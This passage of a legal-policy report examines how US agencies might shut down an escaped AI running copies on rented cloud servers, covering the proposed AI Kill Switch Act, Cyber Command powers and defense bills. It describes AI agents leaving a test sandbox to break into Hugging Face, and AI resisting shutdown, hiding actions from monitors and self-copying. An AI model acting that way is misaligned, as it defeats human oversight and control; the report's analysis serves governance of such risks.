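Providers' contracts could discourage disclosure even in an emergency. Emergency disclosure is voluntary, but AWS promises to disclose content only when the law requires it, so a lawyer might hesitate. Few customers would sue over a disclosure that saved patients, though, and the agreement would limit their damages. CoreWeave's standard terms avoid the problem by letting the company disclose information to protect public safety.

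Cyber Command could use its immediate response authority to help the hospitals. Its authority to delete the AI from an unwilling customer's server is much less certain, and a president who wanted that done would probably have to rely on disputed emergency powers.

Suspending an account could put patients at risk. If one of the ten stolen accounts belongs to a hospital, the program that manages its drug pumps may be running beside the AI. Microsoft states in its terms that its services are not designed for uses where a failure could kill someone, and it requires customers to plan for interruptions. Those terms would help Microsoft in a lawsuit, but they would not keep the pumps working. The provider should call the hospital before suspending that account, even if the call gives the AI a few more minutes.

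## What changes to the law have been proposed?

No bill known to be before Congress would clearly let the NSA or Cyber Command disable a rogue AI on a private American server. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down its own system. The bill would give the Defense Department no role, and an order would do little about copies the company no longer controls. Some security experts want Cyber Command to do more inside the United States, but only in wartime. Supporters of Insurrection Act reform want to make it harder to order military operations inside the country. How these proposals would apply to an escaped AI is inferred here from their wording.

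### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

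OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its models broke into Hugging Face. The draft bill that Lieu posted is dated July 13, before either company had announced anything, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) calls this the breach "behind the bill". The drafters probably had other dangers in mind, which may be why the bill fits the Hugging Face incident badly.

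The bill covers only large AI companies. To be covered, a company must run an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It must also offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

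Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. An incident counts if the AI does any of the following outside a structured test:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
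- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The last trigger is very broad if read literally, because it does not require harm. A customer service program that started giving unauthorized refunds might meet it.

If the secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the company's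 premises if necessary.

A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day after a hearing. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fines for defying an order could quickly ruin it.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

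The bill does not mention the Defense Department, the NSA or Cyber Command. The NSA could still contribute through the director of national intelligence, and CISA could still request military help in the ordinary way. But the company would carry out the shutdown, and the bill does not let a government operator enter a computer to delete an AI.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended; otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in January. By then Lieu will be chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast expects Democrats to control the House, so he would be well placed to sponsor a new version.

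### Would a shutdown order reach the copies?

If the developer is large enough to be covered, the forty copies in Virginia and Oregon would easily count as a loss of control, and the secretary could order the developer to act at once. But the developer has no lawful way to access the accounts.

An order could still require the developer to cancel any passwords or services the copies were using and to preserve records that would help investigators identify the model. But shutting down the developer's public service would cut off its paying customers without stopping any of the forty copies.

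The bill could also be read more strictly, since it requires a company to be able to stop its technology from running and makes no exception for copies outside the company's control. The secretary might conclude that developers must build a remote shutdown mechanism into every copy. That would be hard to do reliably, because whoever controls a machine can usually alter its software, and in the standard case the AI controls the machine.

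An order to the cloud provider would be much more useful, since the provider can suspend the accounts. However, a company that only rents out machines fits the bill's definition poorly, because its customers operate the AI. A provider that also sells access to the same model might be covered, but it could argue that it was not operating the copies in the rented accounts. The secretary could try to add cloud providers when updating the definitions, though a court might reject a rule that departs that far from the statute.

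This gap matters only if the provider refuses to act, since a willing provider can rely on its terms of service. The bill would work better if the AI were still on machines that its developer had rented. For example, CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives CoreWeave few grounds for suspending service, but an order to OpenAI would avoid that problem because OpenAI could stop using the machines itself.

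OpenAI could argue that the exception for structured tests covered the whole episode, because its agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Homeland Security could answer that the exception stopped applying when the agents left their sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to expose a system's flaws, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

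The department's argument is probably stronger. The exception presumably exists so that developers can provoke dangerous behavior without reporting every failure, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day would have good reason to dispute its meaning. The bill covers companies that offer their technology to others, so OpenAI could also point out that one of the models involved was unreleased.

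The exception should cause less trouble in the standard case. Even if the AI escaped during a test, copies that are renting servers a week later are no longer being tested.

The Commerce Department has already caused one company to switch off models, apparently without meaning to. Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A company that runs the model itself can evidently comply with a federal order quickly. The episode also supports the feature of Lieu's bill that would let officials order something narrower, such as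 suspending a single account.

### The case for a larger military role

*Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) makes a detailed case for using Cyber Command at home. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published it in January. It points out that Chinese hackers have already broken into American power, water, transportation and communications systems, and could use that access in a war over Taiwan. CISA and the Coast Guard search for such intruders, but only on a limited basis. Cyber Command has sent teams to do this work more than 85 times, in over 30 countries.

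One proposal would allow Cyber Command, in wartime, to find and expel intruders from American networks too, starting with experienced National Guard units. The permission would cover only operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It would also be limited to "Section 9" companies, where the government has found that a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

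Under the proposal, Cyber Command would stay on the military's own networks until a war began, unless it was supporting a civilian agency or had an appropriate form of consent. That is close to the current position, so the proposal would change almost nothing in the standard case, where there is no war and the rented servers in Virginia are ordinary cloud machines. Even during a war with China, the new permission would let Cyber Command remove a rogue AI from a power company's control system but not from the cloud accounts the AI was using to attack.

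Kramer and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal. They accept that hunting on private networks would raise privacy concerns and might require changes to privacy law, and they chose operational technology partly because it does not usually hold personal information. They also note that Cyber Command lacks the resources to protect every important company.

Their plans for private companies might help more against a rogue AI. They want the largest cloud providers to share information about malicious customers and work together to keep those customers off their networks, using existing terms of service. If copies of an AI were moving from one provider to another, this cooperation could stop them faster than a military team could. The government would still have to avoid directing the providers so closely that a court treated them as its agents.

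### The case for tighter limits

Civil liberties advocates have good reason to worry about military searches of private networks, even if the first permission is narrow. Kramer and colleagues quote the policy analyst James Lewis, who wrote in 2015 that any larger government role in defending networks would raise privacy objections, and that those objections "are reasonable". Some members of Congress are also pressing for a warrant requirement as a condition of renewing Section 702.

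Supporters of reform want to narrow the Insurrection Act, the broadest exception to the ban on military law enforcement. The group convened by the American Law Institute in 2024 recommended removing old terms such as "combination" and "assemblage". Its proposal would have allowed a deployment only when violence overwhelmed civilian authorities, and for no more than 30 days unless Congress agreed to extend it. Senator Richard Blumenthal's Insurrection Act of 2025 would similarly narrow the grounds for deployment, require Congress to approve any deployment beyond a short period, and give courts a clearer role.

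These reformers were thinking about soldiers in the streets, but their changes would also limit the Act's use against a rogue AI. The Act's current wording might just be broad enough to cover software, but a requirement for overwhelming violence would be much harder to meet. An AI killing hospital patients might qualify, but one stealing money and computing time would not.

A time limit would do little to restrain a cyber operation that lasted only minutes. Prompt reporting and court review would matter more, because they would still apply after the operation ended.

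### Speed, abuse and secrecy

Supporters of a larger military role can fairly say that requesting military help is currently slow. Kramer and colleagues propose that Cyber Command, CISA and the companies make their plans before a war, so that the teams could start work immediately.

But legal approval doesn't always cause the delay. After the Hugging Face breach, it took a week to learn whose agents were responsible, and giving Cyber Command permission to act would not have shortened that. The argument for changing the law to allow a faster response is strongest for targets like a small water utility, which has nobody to call who can shut the attacker off.

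The Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. Orders under the Act could take effect immediately, but a company could wait 15 days before reporting an incident. The government might hear about it sooner from a victim, as the FBI did in July.

The two sides' main disagreement about abuse is whether written limits would prevent it. Kramer and colleagues would let the government use what it learned only for cybersecurity, never to regulate a company's lawful activity. If a company had not agreed to a search in advance, Cyber Command would have to meet the Fourth Amendment's test of reasonableness, get a warrant, or both.

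Skeptics can reply that the executive branch would enforce most of these limits on itself, and that the Pentagon relaxed its own rules for the troops in Los Angeles. A rule that applies only "in wartime" also depends on who decides whether there is a war. A power created for use against Chinese hackers could later be used for other purposes, and Healey and Rosenzweig warn about operations against a president's domestic opponents.

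A civilian agency could abuse its powers too. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could order the company to cut off particular users. The company could appeal, but the bill gives those users no appeal of their own. Since almost any unintended goal can count as a loss of control, a secretary looking for an excuse to use these powers would probably find one quickly.

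Kramer and colleagues argue that officials classify too much. Attackers already know what their own malware does, so keeping the details from the companies under attack mostly hurts the defenders. That argument applies less well to a rogue AI. Some secrecy is unavoidable in that case, because the AI could read what the government publishes and learn how investigators were recognizing its copies.

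One proposed privacy safeguard would bar the military from keeping sensitive data after its immediate use. This would protect customers, but it could also destroy the evidence of which files an operator had opened, making the military harder to hold to account. A sensible rule would require the military to delete the customers' data but keep a record of every command the operator typed.

The Kill Switch Act would provide more accountability than a secret military operation, because a named official has to make a decision, Congress gets a report and a company can go to court. Outsiders might learn little, since the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public records laws, but the company would at least know who had ordered the shutdown.

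None of these proposals would help the FBI get a warrant when no human has committed a crime, or settle whether the Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers covers software. An amendment to address either problem could be quite short, and it would help the FBI, which already has the clearest authority of any agency to enter American computers.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress usually changes Cyber Command's powers through the annual defense authorization bill. The armed services committees sent the Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and the House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to their full chambers on June 15, 2026. The House had passed its version by July 22, but Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

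No section title in either committee's version refers to military operations on private American networks or to an AI that has escaped control. Several sections concern the existing ways of getting military help. The House committee's section 1065 is titled "Extended deadline to reassess necessity of use of immediate response authority". Commanders currently have to reassess within 72 hours whether the authority is still needed, so a longer deadline would suit an incident in which new copies of the AI kept appearing. Section 1075 of the Senate bill deals with documenting "verbal approval of requests for assistance", which could make it easier to establish later who agreed to what.

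Section 1005 of the Senate bill is titled "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security". The title could cover a Cyber Command team working for CISA, but the section is the last in a group on budgets and accounting, so its purpose may be narrower.

Other sections would have the military work more closely with private companies. The Senate bill would include more entities in Cyber Command's coordination with the private sector. The House committee's version would include critical infrastructure in the combatant commands' planning and exercises, and would set up a pilot program for a civilian cybersecurity reserve. It would also reauthorize the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which Kramer and colleagues cite as authority for companies to monitor and defend their own networks.

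Both bills address AI that the Pentagon uses or buys. The Senate bill has a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors, which might help if an employee tried to release a model. Another section sets security standards for the Pentagon's own AI agents.

The House bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents, and it treats testing very differently from the Kill Switch Act. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the program would track and fix incidents that arise from the "development, testing, procurement, fielding, or operation" of AI systems. It would therefore cover an agent that escaped during a test, but only if the test involved an AI system within the Defense Department. It would not cover a commercial developer's escaped model.
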